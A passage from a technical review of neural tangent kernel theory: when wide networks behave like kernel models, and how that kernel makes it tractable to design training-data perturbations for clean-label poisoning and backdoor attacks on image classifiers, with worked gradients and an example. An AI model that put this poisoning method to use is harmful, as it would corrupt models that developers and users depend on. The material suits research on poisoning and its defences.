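The bound on the required width is loose even for the kernel at initialization. Arora and colleagues require a width of order L⁶/ε⁴, times a logarithm, for the kernel of a network with L hidden layers to be within a relative error of about ε of its infinite-width limit. For one hidden layer and a 10% error, that width is 10,000 times the logarithm and an unknown constant. In contrast, the ReLU kernel worked out by hand earlier has a standard deviation of √(3/m) at width m, which is 10% at a width of only 300.

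These widths are sufficient, but nobody has shown that they are necessary. Du and colleagues used only the simplest probability inequalities, to keep the proof clean, and expected better ones to reduce the required width. They also ran experiments on 1,000 random points with random labels, at widths far below the theoretical threshold. Wider networks had fewer switches and smaller weight movements, consistent with the theory. The theorems establish the direction of the effect and an upper limit on its rate, but whether a particular network is wide enough has to be measured.

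*Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (2026) finds that deep ReLU networks trained by gradient descent can generalize at least comparably to kernel methods. This result is not enough for designing perturbations, because two methods can be equally accurate on clean data and still respond differently to changes in the training set.

### Small steps of plain gradient descent

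The theorem in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* requires a learning rate below 2/(λ_min + λ_max), where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the kernel matrix. For the two inputs 60° apart in the earlier example, the eigenvalues are 0.529 and 1.471, so the limit is 1. Above 2/λ_max, which is 1.36 here, the linearized network's error grows without bound because each step overshoots by more than the error it was correcting.

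A real network can survive such a learning rate, but its kernel changes a lot. The simplest example has a hidden layer without any nonlinearity. Its output at the input 1 is f = u · v/√m, where u and v are lists of m weights, and the label is 0. The kernel is K = (|u|² + |v|²)/m, which starts near 2. One step of gradient descent gives exactly

f → f (1 − ηK + η²f²/m) and K → K + (ηf²/m)(ηK − 4).

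With m = 100, η = 1.25 and a starting output of 1, the linearized model multiplies the error by −1.5 at every step. The actual network does almost the same at first, and its output swings out to 3.4 by the fourth step. By then f²/m is large enough to reduce K noticeably. The steps then overshoot less, the error dies out, and K settles near 1.0, half its starting value. Researchers call this the catapult effect, which occurs when ηK starts between 2 and 4.

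Greater width does not prevent the swing. With m = 10,000 and the same starting output, it comes about six steps later and is ten times as large, and K again falls to about 1.0.

The choice of optimizer also matters. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* extends the formulas to gradient descent with momentum, which averages gradients over recent steps. Adam, a popular optimizer for large models, is harder to describe with these formulas because it divides each component of the gradient by a running estimate of that component's size. On the first step, every weight therefore moves by about η whether its gradient is large or small. If that step is on x′, the output at x changes in proportion to the inner product of ∇f(x) with the signs of ∇f(x′). This quantity is not symmetric in the two inputs, so it is not a kernel, and the formulas for kernel regression do not apply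 without changes.

### Inputs that are not too similar

All the results for unlimited training time require the kernel matrix's smallest eigenvalue to be positive. Du and colleagues prove that this holds for their network if no two training inputs are parallel, meaning none is a multiple of another. The twelve points on the circle in the previous section violated this condition because they included opposite pairs. Jacot and colleagues prove that the smallest eigenvalue is positive for distinct inputs of length 1 when the network has at least one hidden layer, biases and a non-polynomial activation function.

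A tiny positive eigenvalue satisfies the theorems but makes the approximation worse in practice. If two inputs are 1° apart, the ReLU kernel's smallest eigenvalue λ is 0.0029, compared with 0.529 at 60°. If their labels are +1 and −1, the linearized network's weights must move a distance of √(yᵀK⁻¹y) to fit them, which is 26 at 1° and 1.9 at 60°. Curvature has far more effect over the longer distance, so the network must be much wider for the linear approximation to stay accurate. A width bound proportional to 1/λ⁴ is about a billion times larger at 1° than at 60°. If the two labels are equal, the distance is only about 1, and the inputs' similarity does not worsen the approximation.

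### A linear output layer

The kernel can change substantially during training, at any width, if the network ends with a nonlinear function. Such a network has output g(f(x)), where f is a wide network with kernel K, and by the chain rule its kernel is g′(f(x)) g′(f(x′)) K(x, x′). Training changes f by an amount that does not shrink with width, so the two derivatives change as well. With g = tanh, an output that goes from 0 to 0.9 takes g′ from 1 to 0.19, and the kernel of that input with itself falls to under 4% of its starting value, even though each weight hardly moves.

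Liu and colleagues prove that a nonlinear output layer keeps the Hessian from vanishing as the width grows. Inserting one narrow layer into an otherwise wide network generally has a similar effect, even if the narrow layer is linear. The softmax function that turns a classifier's outputs into probabilities does not have this effect, because we can count it as part of the loss. Liu and colleagues also construct wide networks that gradient descent provably trains to zero error even though the kernel changes substantially, so successful training is not evidence that the kernel stayed constant.

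### Depth small relative to width

Most of the theorems fix the depth and let the width grow. Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, let both grow in fully connected ReLU networks with L layers of width m. They find that the average of K(x, x)² over random initializations, divided by the square of the average of K(x, x), is e^(5L/m) up to constant factors. This ratio would be 1 if the kernel were not random. For 10 layers of width 1,000 the exponential is 1.05, but for 100 layers of width 100 it is about 148. If depth and width grow in proportion, the kernel stays random however large the network becomes.

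At a fixed width, the kernel also changes more during training in deeper networks. Hanin and Nica calculate that, for a given learning rate, one training step on a single example changes the kernel by an average relative amount of order L²/(m n₀) × e^(5L/m), where L is the depth, m is the width and n₀ is the number of input values. They conjecture that networks with a small but non-zero ratio of depth to width could be stable enough to train and still learn features from the data. Typical convolutional networks are much wider than they are deep, which favours the kernel approximation, although the proofs cover only fully connected networks.

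*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) uses physics-style calculations and finds the same ratio, with the leading corrections to the infinite-width prediction scaling as depth divided by width. Calculating such corrections requires tracking how the kernel changes. *Neural Tangent Kernel: A Survey* (2022) describes the resulting chain of equations, in which the NTK determines how fast the outputs change, a third-order kernel determines how fast the NTK changes, a fourth-order kernel determines how fast the third-order kernel changes, and so on without end. Estimating how quickly the higher-order kernels shrink with width shows where one can cut the chain and keep the answer accurate to order 1/m.

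Even at infinite width, great depth makes the kernel uninformative. *Mean-field Behaviour of Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Neural Networks* (Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau, 2019) proves that, as layers are added, the infinite-width kernel approaches either the same value for every pair of different inputs or a function that ignores the angle between them. Kernel regression then can't be used to distinguish new images. For most choices of the initial weight and bias variances, the kernel converges exponentially fast in the depth L. At a boundary between these choices, called the edge of chaos, the kernel divided by L converges much more slowly, at a rate of order (log L)/L.

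In tests on MNIST digits with 3-layer networks, both the linearized model and ordinary training learned the task from any initialization. With 30 layers, both needed an edge-of-chaos initialization. With 300 layers, the linearized model was no better than guessing, at about 10% accuracy, while ordinary training still worked from the edge of chaos. So the deepest network must have learned in a way that the kernel model does not capture.

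### Length of training

The kernel changes for as long as the weights keep moving. With squared loss and a positive smallest eigenvalue, the error shrinks exponentially, so the weights move only a finite distance in total and the approximation can hold however long training runs. With cross-entropy loss and no penalty or label smoothing, the approximation can hold only if training stops early enough, according to the result by Yu and colleagues described earlier.

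The accuracy of the approximation also depends on the size of the dataset. The theorems apply to a fixed training set as the width increases. In the experiments in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, the gap between a network and its linearized version grew with the number of training examples and shrank with the width. A width adequate for a few hundred images may therefore be too small for 50,000.

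### Output scale

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, argue that the kernel's constancy has less to do with width than with the scale of the output. They coined the term "lazy training" for training in which a model stays close to its linear approximation. Lazy training occurs when the loss falls a long way before the gradient has changed much. For squared loss, comparing the two rates gives the criterion

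κ = (initial error) × (curvature) / (gradient length)²,

and training is lazy if κ is much smaller than 1.

Multiplying the output by a large constant α multiplies the curvature by α and the squared gradient by α², so κ shrinks as 1/α, provided that the initial error stays bounded. This holds for any model, even one with a single parameter. For example, f = α(w² − 1) starts at w = 1 with output 0. Fitting the label 1 requires w² = 1 + 1/α. The kernel is 4α²w², so training multiplies it by 1 + 1/α. The kernel doubles for α = 1 and grows by 1% for α = 100, so the model is lazy if α is large.

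The model's output must start at or near zero. Otherwise α multiplies the starting output too, so the initial error grows and κ doesn't shrink. Chizat and colleagues prove that when the starting output is zero, the gap between the model and its linearized version is of order 1/α over any fixed training time. For squared loss, their bound grows with the square of the number of steps. They also found that convolutional networks performed worse when forced into the lazy regime, and concluded that lazy training is unlikely to explain the success of deep learning.

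Liu and colleagues object that the networks Jacot and colleagues studied meet the criterion because their width makes the curvature small, not because their output is multiplied by α. Multiplying the output by α is equivalent to dividing the labels by α, which nobody does in practice. In those networks, the initial output and error are of order 1.

Whether widening a network lowers κ and makes training lazy depends on the choice of scaling. In a network with one hidden layer and a factor of 1/√m in front of the sum, the curvature is of order 1/√m and the squared gradient is of order 1, so their ratio vanishes as the width m grows. With a factor of 1/m instead, both are of order 1/m, so their ratio stays of order 1 and extra width does not make training lazy.

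Most practitioners use the standard parameterization, which has no such factor and uses smaller initial weights instead. The network initially computes the same function, but its gradients are larger, so the learning rate must fall as 1/m to keep training stable. With that learning rate, *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* proves the same convergence to a linear model.

### Scalings in which infinitely wide networks learn features

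The factor 1/m leads to the mean-field limit, where the network's output is an average over its hidden units. The learning rate must then grow in proportion to m so that the speed of training doesn't shrink to zero as m increases.

| | Factor 1/√m | Factor 1/m |
|---|---|---|
| Output before training | Order 1 | Order 1/√m |
| Learning rate | Order 1 | Order m |
| Movement of each hidden weight | Order 1/√m | Order 1 |
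| Relative change in the kernel | Order 1/√m | Order 1 |
| Infinite-width limit | Kernel regression | An evolving distribution of hidden units |

In the mean-field limit, each hidden unit changes substantially and can learn to respond to a pattern that matters for the task. This is called feature learning, and it changes the kernel. A partial differential equation describes how the distribution of the units' weights evolves, but it has no general solution like the matrix exponential of the previous section. We therefore no longer have an explicit formula for the prediction in terms of the training data that we could differentiate directly.

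The original mean-field results cover networks with one hidden layer. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, treat deeper ones. They consider every way of scaling each layer's multiplier, initial weights and learning rate by powers of the width. Under some of these scalings, training diverges or makes no progress. They prove that each of the others has an infinite-width limit that either learns features or follows a fixed kernel, but not both. Their maximal-update parameterization lets every layer change as much as possible without making training unstable. For one hidden layer, it is equivalent to the mean-field scaling.

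An NTK surrogate used to design a perturbation does not necessarily approximate a wide target model well. If the target's developer uses the maximal-update parameterization, widening the model brings it closer to a limit that the NTK does not describe.

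## How closely do networks of realistic size follow the kernel?

The theorems guarantee agreement only at widths far beyond those in common use, so researchers have trained ordinary networks and compared them with the kernel. They can compare outputs on individual inputs, accuracy on a test set, or how the outputs change when the training data changes. Most experiments measure accuracy, but designing a perturbation depends mainly on predicting the response to changed data, which a kernel can get wrong even when it predicts accuracy well.

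### Accuracy on CIFAR-10

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, and its width is measured by its number of channels (filters per layer). Arora and colleagues devised the first efficient algorithm for computing the infinite-width kernels of such networks exactly. They compared kernel regression on CIFAR-10 with trained networks of 1,024 channels, using squared loss without data augmentation, batch normalization or other common aids. Some networks flatten the last convolutional layer into a list before the output layer, while the others first average each channel over the whole image (global average pooling).

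| Layers | Network, flattened | Kernel, flattened | Network, pooled | Kernel, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.0% | 64.5% | 63.8% | 70.5% |
| 4 | 60.2% | 65.5% | 80.9% | 75.9% |
| 6 | 64.1% | 66.0% | 83.8% | 76.7% |
| 11 | 69.5% | 65.9% | 82.9% | 77.4% |
| 21 | 75.6% | 64.1% | 83.3% | 77.1% |

The best network is about 6 percentage points more accurate than the best kernel, but several of the shallow networks are less accurate than their kernels. Pooling improves both methods at every depth. Without pooling, increasing the depth from 3 layers to 21 raises the network's accuracy by almost 16 points, while the kernel's stays between 64% and 66%.

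These kernels assume infinite width, and an empirical kernel from a small untrained network can do much worse. Arora and colleagues compared the two on the task of telling aeroplanes from cars, using random networks with 128 channels and 11 layers for the empirical kernel. With pooling, the empirical kernel reached 56.6% accuracy, barely above guessing, compared with 95.4% for the exact kernel. Without pooling, the figures were 87.8% and 93.1%.

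The kernel does best against trained networks when data are scarce. *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks* (2019) compared a 14-layer convolutional kernel with ResNet-34, a standard image classifier, on small random samples of CIFAR-10. With 320 training images, the kernel scored 36.6% and ResNet-34 scored 33.2%. With 640 images, the kernel led by one percentage point, and with 1,280 images, ResNet-34 could overtake it.

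### Averaging and training choices

Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, investigated which features of ordinary training cause the differences between finite networks and the kernel. They first trained networks on CIFAR-10 with squared loss and a small learning rate, as the theory requires, and then changed one thing at a time. The fully connected network had 3 layers of width 2,048, and the convolutional ones had 8 layers of 512 channels.

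| Network | Single network | Average of 64 networks | Infinite-width kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 46.2% | 58.1% | 58.3% |
| Convolutional, flattened | 60.7% | 71.3% | 66.8% |
| Convolutional, pooled | 80.6% | 85.2% | 77.0% |

Averaging the outputs of 64 networks with different random starts removes most of the random term that the kernel's mean prediction leaves out. For the fully connected network, this closes the whole gap with the kernel. For the flattened convolutional network, an average of *linearized* versions reaches 65.5%, close to the kernel, but an average of the actual networks reaches 71.3%. Most of this difference must come from the nonlinearity of training, since both averages remove most of the random term.

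Common training practices move networks further from the kernel. Weight decay (a penalty on the size of the weights) and early stopping raise the flattened convolutional network's accuracy from 60.7% to 75.9%, well above its kernel's. Large learning rates also make networks depart from the kernel, though their effect on accuracy varies a lot between architectures. A developer who wants a good classifier will probably use several of these practices at once.

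A linearized network with pooling trained slowly because pooling makes the kernel's eigenvalues more unequal, by a factor of about 1,024 (the number of pixels) at initialization. After more than 10 million steps, the network still fitted less than 90% of its training images and classified only about 70% of test images correctly. Poor results from a linearized model can therefore come from incomplete training rather than a failure of the kernel theory.

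### How error falls with more data

The ranking of two methods can reverse depending on dataset size, as it did for ResNet-34. *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran, 2022) therefore compared how quickly error falls as the training set grows. For many methods, error is roughly proportional to n^(−β), where n is the number of training examples, so a larger β means error falls faster.

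The experiment needed far more images than CIFAR-10 contains, so it used a large set of realistic synthetic images to train a small convolutional network to tell dogs from horses. The conditions favoured the kernel: squared loss, the scaling under which the network converges to the NTK, and a learning rate low enough for the linearized model to converge.

| Model | Exponent β | Fall in error when the data double |
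|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | 19% |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | 14% |
| Empirical kernel at initialization | 0.185 | 12% |
| Empirical kernel after training on 16,000 images | 0.103 | 7% |
| Empirical kernel after training on 64,000 images | 0.097 | 6.5% |

At these rates, halving the error takes about 10 times as much data for the network and 26 times as much for the infinite-width kernel. The network kept its advantage when Vyas and colleagues changed the learning rate, the batch size, the use of momentum and the stopping rule. It was also ahead at widths of 16 and 1,024 channels, with exponents of 0.276 and 0.279, so a 64-fold increase in width brought it no closer to the kernel by this measure.

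Convergence does show up when the training set is small. On 1,000 images of house-number digits, with the task of telling odd from even, Vyas and colleagues widened a five-layer network to 4,096 channels. Its accuracy first improved and then declined towards that of the infinite-width kernel. So the limit is real, but a developer who wants accuracy has a reason to stop well short of it. (Lee and colleagues found that wider was better in most of their settings, with a similar exception for one convolutional network.)

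### The kernel during training

*On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel of Standard Finite-Width Convolutional Neural Network* (2020) points out that if a network and its linearization behave alike, the network has not learned significant new features. The most direct way to look for feature learning is to recompute the empirical kernel during training.

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, measured how the kernel changed as ResNet20, a small residual network, trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They measured the distance between two kernel matrices as one minus their cosine similarity, so multiplying the whole kernel by a constant counts as no change. The kernel changed very fast for the first two or three epochs (passes through the training data) and then at a slow, steady rate. The pattern was the same when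 they kept the learning rate constant, so scheduled cuts did not cause it.

They also tested how useful the changed kernel was by training the network normally for some number of epochs, then replacing it with its linear approximation and training only that. Linearizing after three or four epochs instead of at the start cut the final error by at least a factor of three. Linearizing after 30 to 90 epochs gave about the same error as 200 epochs of ordinary training. However, this test overstates the kernel's usefulness, because the linear approximation starts from the outputs the network has already learned.

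Vyas and colleagues dispute the account of a fast phase followed by a slow one. They fitted each intermediate kernel from scratch, without the network's learned outputs, and plotted its error against training time on logarithmic axes. The error stayed constant for about 140 steps, or half an epoch, and then fell along a nearly straight line until late in training. A straight line on such a plot means that the error falls by the same fraction each time training time doubles, which looks like a slowdown on a linear axis of epochs. The two sets of measurements are compatible, and in both the kernel keeps changing long after the first few epochs. The kernel from initialization describes only a brief period at the start of this training run.

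The architecture also affects how far the kernel moves during training. *Truth or Backpropaganda?* (2019) compared kernels before and after training in several networks, and Lee and colleagues cite its observation that wide residual networks do not behave as the infinite-width limit predicts. This observation is relevant to Yuan and Wu's work because ResNet18, one of the networks they target with their perturbations, is residual.

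### What a trained kernel captures

The infinite-width kernel does not depend on the labels, so it cannot reflect which differences between images matter for the task. A kernel computed from a trained network can reflect those differences, because the network's weights were trained on the labels.

For example, suppose the one-hidden-layer ReLU network from earlier is trained to output +1 for points on the right half of the unit circle and −1 for points on the left. Inputs at 80° and 100° have opposite labels, but the infinite-width kernel gives them a similarity of 0.89 because they are only 20° apart. Suppose, as an idealization, that training has turned every hidden unit's weights to point directly left or right. No unit is then active for both inputs, so their similarity is zero and a training step on one no longer changes the network's output on the other.

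Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks*, call a kernel well aligned with a task when most of the pattern to be learned lies along its eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. If the alignment is poor, a network that can change its features has an advantage.

*Properties of the After Kernel* (Long, 2021) examines how training changes the kernels of real networks. The networks had about 100,000 parameters and learned to distinguish 3s from 8s or 5s from 6s in MNIST, or cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. Long fitted a support vector machine with the kernel from various points in training and averaged the results over ten runs. The support vector machine was much more accurate with the trained kernel than with the initial one for fully connected networks on the digits and for a convolutional network on cats and dogs. For the convolutional network on the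 digits, the initial kernel already worked fairly well. During much of training, the support vector machine was more accurate than the network its kernel came from, though the network later caught up. Apparently the network finds useful features first and learns to use them well afterwards.

To see what had changed, Long altered test images and computed the similarity between the gradients for each original and its altered copy. Swapping the top-left and bottom-right quarters of an image keeps its local textures but destroys its overall layout. In the convolutional networks, the swapped image was less similar to the original under the trained kernel than under the initial one, so training had made the kernel more sensitive to layout. In most cases, training also made the kernel more tolerant of one-pixel shifts, small rotations and slight zooms, but the kernel of the convolutional network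 trained on cats and dogs became much less tolerant of rotation.

The kernel of a trained network accounts for most of the network's advantage in accuracy. Vyas and colleagues trained a network on n images, then fitted the trained network's kernel to n fresh images and got an error close to the network's own. *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) likewise reports that kernel regression on the full CIFAR-10 dataset improved when the kernel came from trained weights. Widening the network also helped, but only up to a point.

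The drawback for a designer is that someone has to train a network to obtain such a kernel, and the kernel is specific to that network's training data. A kernel from a network trained on 16,000 images roughly matches the network at that dataset size, but it falls behind as the dataset grows because the network keeps learning better features. The exponents in the table above show how quickly this happens.

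### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model a little further on a new task. There are good reasons to expect the kernel to fit better here than in training from scratch. The model already has useful features, and if the new task resembles the old one, the initial error is small. This lowers the laziness criterion κ of Chizat and colleagues, provided the curvature and gradients are comparable. If the starting weights are public, a designer can also compute the empirical kernel from the same weights the target's developer will use. This removes the random difference between the infinite-width kernel and the network's own, except in any newly added layers.

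In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested 14 language tasks and found that fine-tuning often follows the kernel if a prompt turns the task into filling in a missing word. To classify a film review, for example, one can append "It was" and a blank, and compare the probabilities of "great" and "terrible". The model was originally trained to fill in blanks, so the new task is close to what it already does. They also adapted the kernel to Adam, whose steps the standard NTK does not describe. Their models were much smaller than today's leading ones and their training sets were small, so the finding may not hold for long fine-tuning runs on large models.

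The image experiments point to similar limits. Fort and colleagues found that after ResNet20's first few epochs, linearized training performed about as well as ordinary training at a very low learning rate, but at the usual, higher rates a gap persisted for tens of epochs. Dataset size also matters. If fine-tuning behaves like the dog-and-horse experiments, the pretrained kernel should be adequate for a few hundred new examples and increasingly inadequate for hundreds of thousands.

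### From accuracy to the response to changed data

Similar accuracy is weak evidence of similar outputs. Arora and colleagues' best pooled network scored 83.8% and their best kernel 77.4%, so the two could disagree on anywhere from 6% to 39% of the test images. Lee and colleagues found that the covariance kernel of an untrained network, which corresponds to training only the last layer, usually did slightly better than the NTK, with 78.0% against 77.0% for the pooled architecture. Choosing between the kernels by accuracy would therefore usually favor the one that leaves out the training of all earlier layers.

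There is good direct evidence that the outputs of wide networks follow the infinite-width kernel's predictions under controlled conditions, as with the fully connected networks of width 8,192 described earlier. There is no comparable evidence for residual networks trained with large learning rates, and the changes that Fort and colleagues measured make close agreement unlikely.

The response to changed data is a separate matter even when the outputs agree. Adding 0.01 sin(1000z) to a function of z changes its value by at most 0.01 but its slope by up to 10. A designer who differentiates the kernel's prediction with respect to a training pixel is using a slope. In a network that learns features, this slope has two parts:

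change in prediction = change with the kernel function held fixed + change because the new data produce a different kernel function.

The infinite-width formula and a kernel taken from a trained network and then frozen both contain only the first part, although the frozen kernel may estimate it better.

Lee and colleagues found that networks of the same general design can respond differently to changed inputs. They shifted or cropped test images and measured the loss of accuracy. A flattened convolutional network with 512 channels lost accuracy as fast as a fully connected one, while a version with 128 channels and weight decay lost much less. Because the experiment altered test images, it is only indirect evidence about the effects of altering training data.

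The closest check so far is the match that Yuan and Wu found between accuracy curves on clean and perturbed images. It covers the right kind of change, but it measures only accuracy and uses a fully connected network, which suits the kernel. A full test would retrain a standard image network after many small changes to its training images and compare each change in output with the kernel's prediction. Attacks can partly substitute for this test, because a perturbation computed on the kernel can succeed against a network only if the two respond similarly enough. Backdoor experiments that swap one surrogate kernel for another sharpen the comparison.

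An attack can work even if the kernel's predictions have considerable error. If the designer may move each pixel up or down by 8/255, the kernel has to get the direction right for enough pixels, and the size of the effect matters less. A certificate requires much more accuracy, because it applies to a real network only if the kernel's outputs have the right sign on the worst dataset the budget allows.

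## Why is it hard to choose training-data perturbations, and what does the kernel make easier?

You can test a perturbation directly by training a network on the perturbed data, but doing this for every candidate would take too much computation. Designers therefore use gradients to search for good perturbations. Computing these gradients requires differentiating through the entire training process, which is also computationally demanding and often produces gradients that are useless. Replacing the training process with the NTK formula makes the gradients straightforward to compute.

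### The two-level problem

Let P be the list of changes to the training inputs X, and let T be the set of all perturbations within the budget. For a clean-label generalization attack, the designer wants to

maximize L(f(X_val; θ*), y_val) over P in T,

where θ* stands for the weights that training on the inputs X + P and the unchanged labels y produces.

The loss L measures error on held-out examples X_val with correct labels y_val. For a backdoor, the designer instead minimizes a loss on held-out images that carry the trigger and have the attacker's chosen label. A nested problem like this is a bilevel optimization problem.

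CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images contain about 154 million pixel values. Nudging them one at a time and retraining would take 154 million training runs. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, gives all 154 million slopes in one backward sweep, provided that every operation between the pixels and the loss is differentiable. By the chain rule,

dL/dP = (dL/dθ*) · (dθ*/dP).

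The first factor is easy. The second describes how every trained weight responds to every training pixel.

### Differentiating through the training steps

One step of gradient descent is θₛ₊₁ = θₛ − ηg(θₛ, P), where g is the gradient of the training loss. Differentiating both sides with respect to P gives

dθₛ₊₁/dP = (I − ηHₛ) dθₛ/dP − η ∂g/∂P,

where Hₛ is the Hessian of the training loss at step s. The last term is the perturbation's direct effect on this step. Every later step then multiplies that effect by another matrix of the form I − ηH.

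If the loss curves downward in some direction, the matrix stretches that direction. A stretch of 1% per step compounds to a factor of about 21,000 after 1,000 steps and 4 × 10²¹ after 5,000. Metz and Freeman (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, warn that in chaotic systems like this, a gradient can be formally correct but useless for optimization. *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (2018) illustrates how such small changes can send training along very different paths by varying the learning rate only between 0.1469 and 0.1484, with all randomness held fixed. That experiment changes a learning rate rather than pixels, but the repeated multiplication is the same. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, report that gradients through standard training routines often come out as plus or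 minus infinity.

The other obstacle is memory, because the backward sweep needs the weights from every step, in reverse order. For a network with 11 million parameters, one copy of the weights takes 44 megabytes, so storing a copy for each of 10,000 steps takes 440 gigabytes. A naive implementation also stores every intermediate result, which according to Engstrom and colleagues would require terabytes even for MNIST.

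A common shortcut is to differentiate through only a few training steps. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022) notes that most methods of this kind stop after tens of steps, although solving the inner problem from scratch may take 100,000 or more. A perturbation computed this way suits a network trained for tens of steps, but the target's developer will train for much longer.

### Replacing training by its end point

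There is a classical shortcut that avoids the training steps altogether. If training ends at a minimum of the training loss, the gradient is zero there, so g(θ*, P) = 0. When P changes slightly, θ* must move so that the gradient stays zero. Therefore

dθ*/dP = −H⁻¹ ∂g/∂P.

This works for support vector machines, ridge regression and logistic regression, whose training losses are convex. When the gradient of a convex loss is zero, the loss is at its minimum.

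The argument fails for neural networks for several reasons. Their loss has many minima, and the condition g = 0 does not determine which one training will reach. The Hessian usually has no inverse. When a network with one output fits n labels exactly under squared loss, at most n directions in weight space have any curvature, so with 11 million parameters and 50,000 examples, almost every direction is flat. Developers also often stop training before the gradient reaches zero.

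The shortcut also takes a lot of time and memory. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) reports that inverting the Hessian for p parameters takes time of order p³ and memory of order p². At 11 million parameters, the matrix alone would fill about 480 terabytes. Iterative solvers avoid storing the matrix, but the designer still has to train to a precise minimum after each change to P.

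One option is to design the perturbation against a convex model, but it may not transfer to a network. In a small experiment by Muñoz-González and colleagues, poisoned digits designed against logistic regression had no effect on a convolutional network.

### What the kernel formula changes

With a fixed kernel, the mean predictions on the held-out inputs after training on the perturbed data are

F(P) = K(X_val, X̂) K(X̂, X̂)⁻¹ (I − e^(−ηK(X̂, X̂)t)) y, with X̂ = X + P.

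The trained weights θ* no longer appear, which leaves a one-level problem of maximizing L(F(P), y_val) over P in T. Yuan and Wu solve it for a finite training time t. In *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels*, Hayase and Oh (2022) use the fully trained version to design backdoor examples because they consider gradients through real training too slow and too noisy.

The kernel works where the classical shortcut fails because the linearized network is linear in its weights, which makes its squared loss convex. The formula also determines which minimum training reaches, since gradient descent never moves the linearized network's weights along a flat direction. The factor containing t accounts for training that stops early. The explosion also disappears because the Hessian of the linearized network has no negative eigenvalues, so with a small enough learning rate the matrices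 I − ηH never lengthen a vector.

For full training, the derivative is short enough to write out. Let α = K⁻¹y be the regression weights, and let β = K⁻¹k, where k is the column of similarities between the new input x and the training inputs. Small changes in the training inputs then give

change in f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ · [change in K(x, xᵢ)] − Σᵢⱼ βᵢαⱼ · [change in K(xᵢ, xⱼ)].

The first sum is the direct effect of moving training inputs closer to x or further away. The second arises because moving the inputs also changes their similarities to one another, so fitting the same labels requires different weights. This second sum makes the best change to one image depend on all the others.

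The kernel entries must in turn be differentiable in the pixels. For the one-hidden-layer ReLU kernel and inputs of length 1,

dK/dφ = −[cos φ + 2(π − φ) sin φ] / 2π.

For deeper networks, software applies the same rules layer by layer.

Differentiating the empirical kernel of a finite ReLU network takes more care, because the kernel jumps whenever a hidden unit switches on or off, and automatic differentiation does not account for these jumps. It would miss the cos φ term in the formula above, which is a third of the slope at 20°. Hayase and Oh, who use an empirical kernel, chose a smooth activation function to satisfy their method's smoothness assumption.

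The outer problem is hard even with an exact gradient, because the loss is not convex in P. Hayase and Oh found that their search always ended close to the images it started from, so the choice of starting images mattered a great deal.

### Two training points turned by 15 degrees

Two training examples illustrate the whole procedure with the ReLU kernel. One input is at 0° on the unit circle with label +1, the other is at 60° with label −1, and the new input to predict is at 20°. The weights are +1.89 and −1.89, as before, because the training inputs are again 60° apart with opposite labels. The new input has similarity 0.890 to the first and 0.698 to the second, so the fully trained prediction is 1.89 × (0.890 − 0.698), or about +0.36.

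Suppose a designer wants this prediction to be negative and may turn each training input by up to 15°. By the derivative formula, the prediction rises by 0.023 for each degree added to the first input's angle and by 0.013 for each degree added to the second's. The designer therefore decreases both angles, to −15° and 45°.

The two training examples are still 60° apart, so the kernel matrix and the weights are unchanged, and the trained network still fits both labels perfectly. But the new input is now 35° from the positive example and 25° from the negative one, with similarities of 0.751 and 0.848. The prediction is about −0.18. Using the slopes alone gives −0.17, so a single gradient was accurate enough even for a fairly large move.

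| Training inputs | Prediction at 20° |
|---|---|
| 0° and 60° (unchanged) | +0.36 |
| −15° and 60° | +0.08 |
| 0° and 45° | +0.12 |
| −15° and 45° | −0.18 |

Neither move alone changes the sign. The effect on individual networks is also much clearer than in the earlier example with inputs at 0° and 90°. The standard deviation of the prediction over random starts is 0.12 before the turn and 0.13 after it, so the share of very wide networks with a positive prediction falls from over 99% to about 8%.

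A budget of 15° is large compared with those for image perturbations. If an image's pixel values vary around their mean with a standard deviation of 0.25, changing every value by 8/255 turns the centred image by about 7° at most. But the designer of an image perturbation can turn each image in thousands of dimensions and coordinate the changes across thousands of images.

### Memory and time

The kernel matrix has n² entries, and solving the regression equations takes a number of operations proportional to n³. Doubling the dataset therefore quadruples the memory and multiplies the time by eight. For 50,000 images, the matrix takes 20 gigabytes in 64-bit numbers, and solving the equations once takes on the order of 10¹⁴ operations. The designer has to repeat this computation at every update of P.

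The empirical kernel takes more memory than the infinite-width kernel because, for each pair of images, it has a separate entry for every pair of outputs. Ameli, van der Heide and colleagues (2025), in *Determinant Estimation under Memory Constraints and Neural Scaling Laws*, calculate that the full matrix takes 2.9 terabytes for MNIST and 13.1 exabytes for ImageNet-1k, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The infinite-width kernel has one entry per pair of images, so for MNIST's ten classes it needs only a hundredth as much memory. Ameli and colleagues took 8.8 days to factorize the full empirical kernel of a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, a matrix with 500,000 rows. They did this to compute its determinant, but a similar factorization would solve the regression equations.

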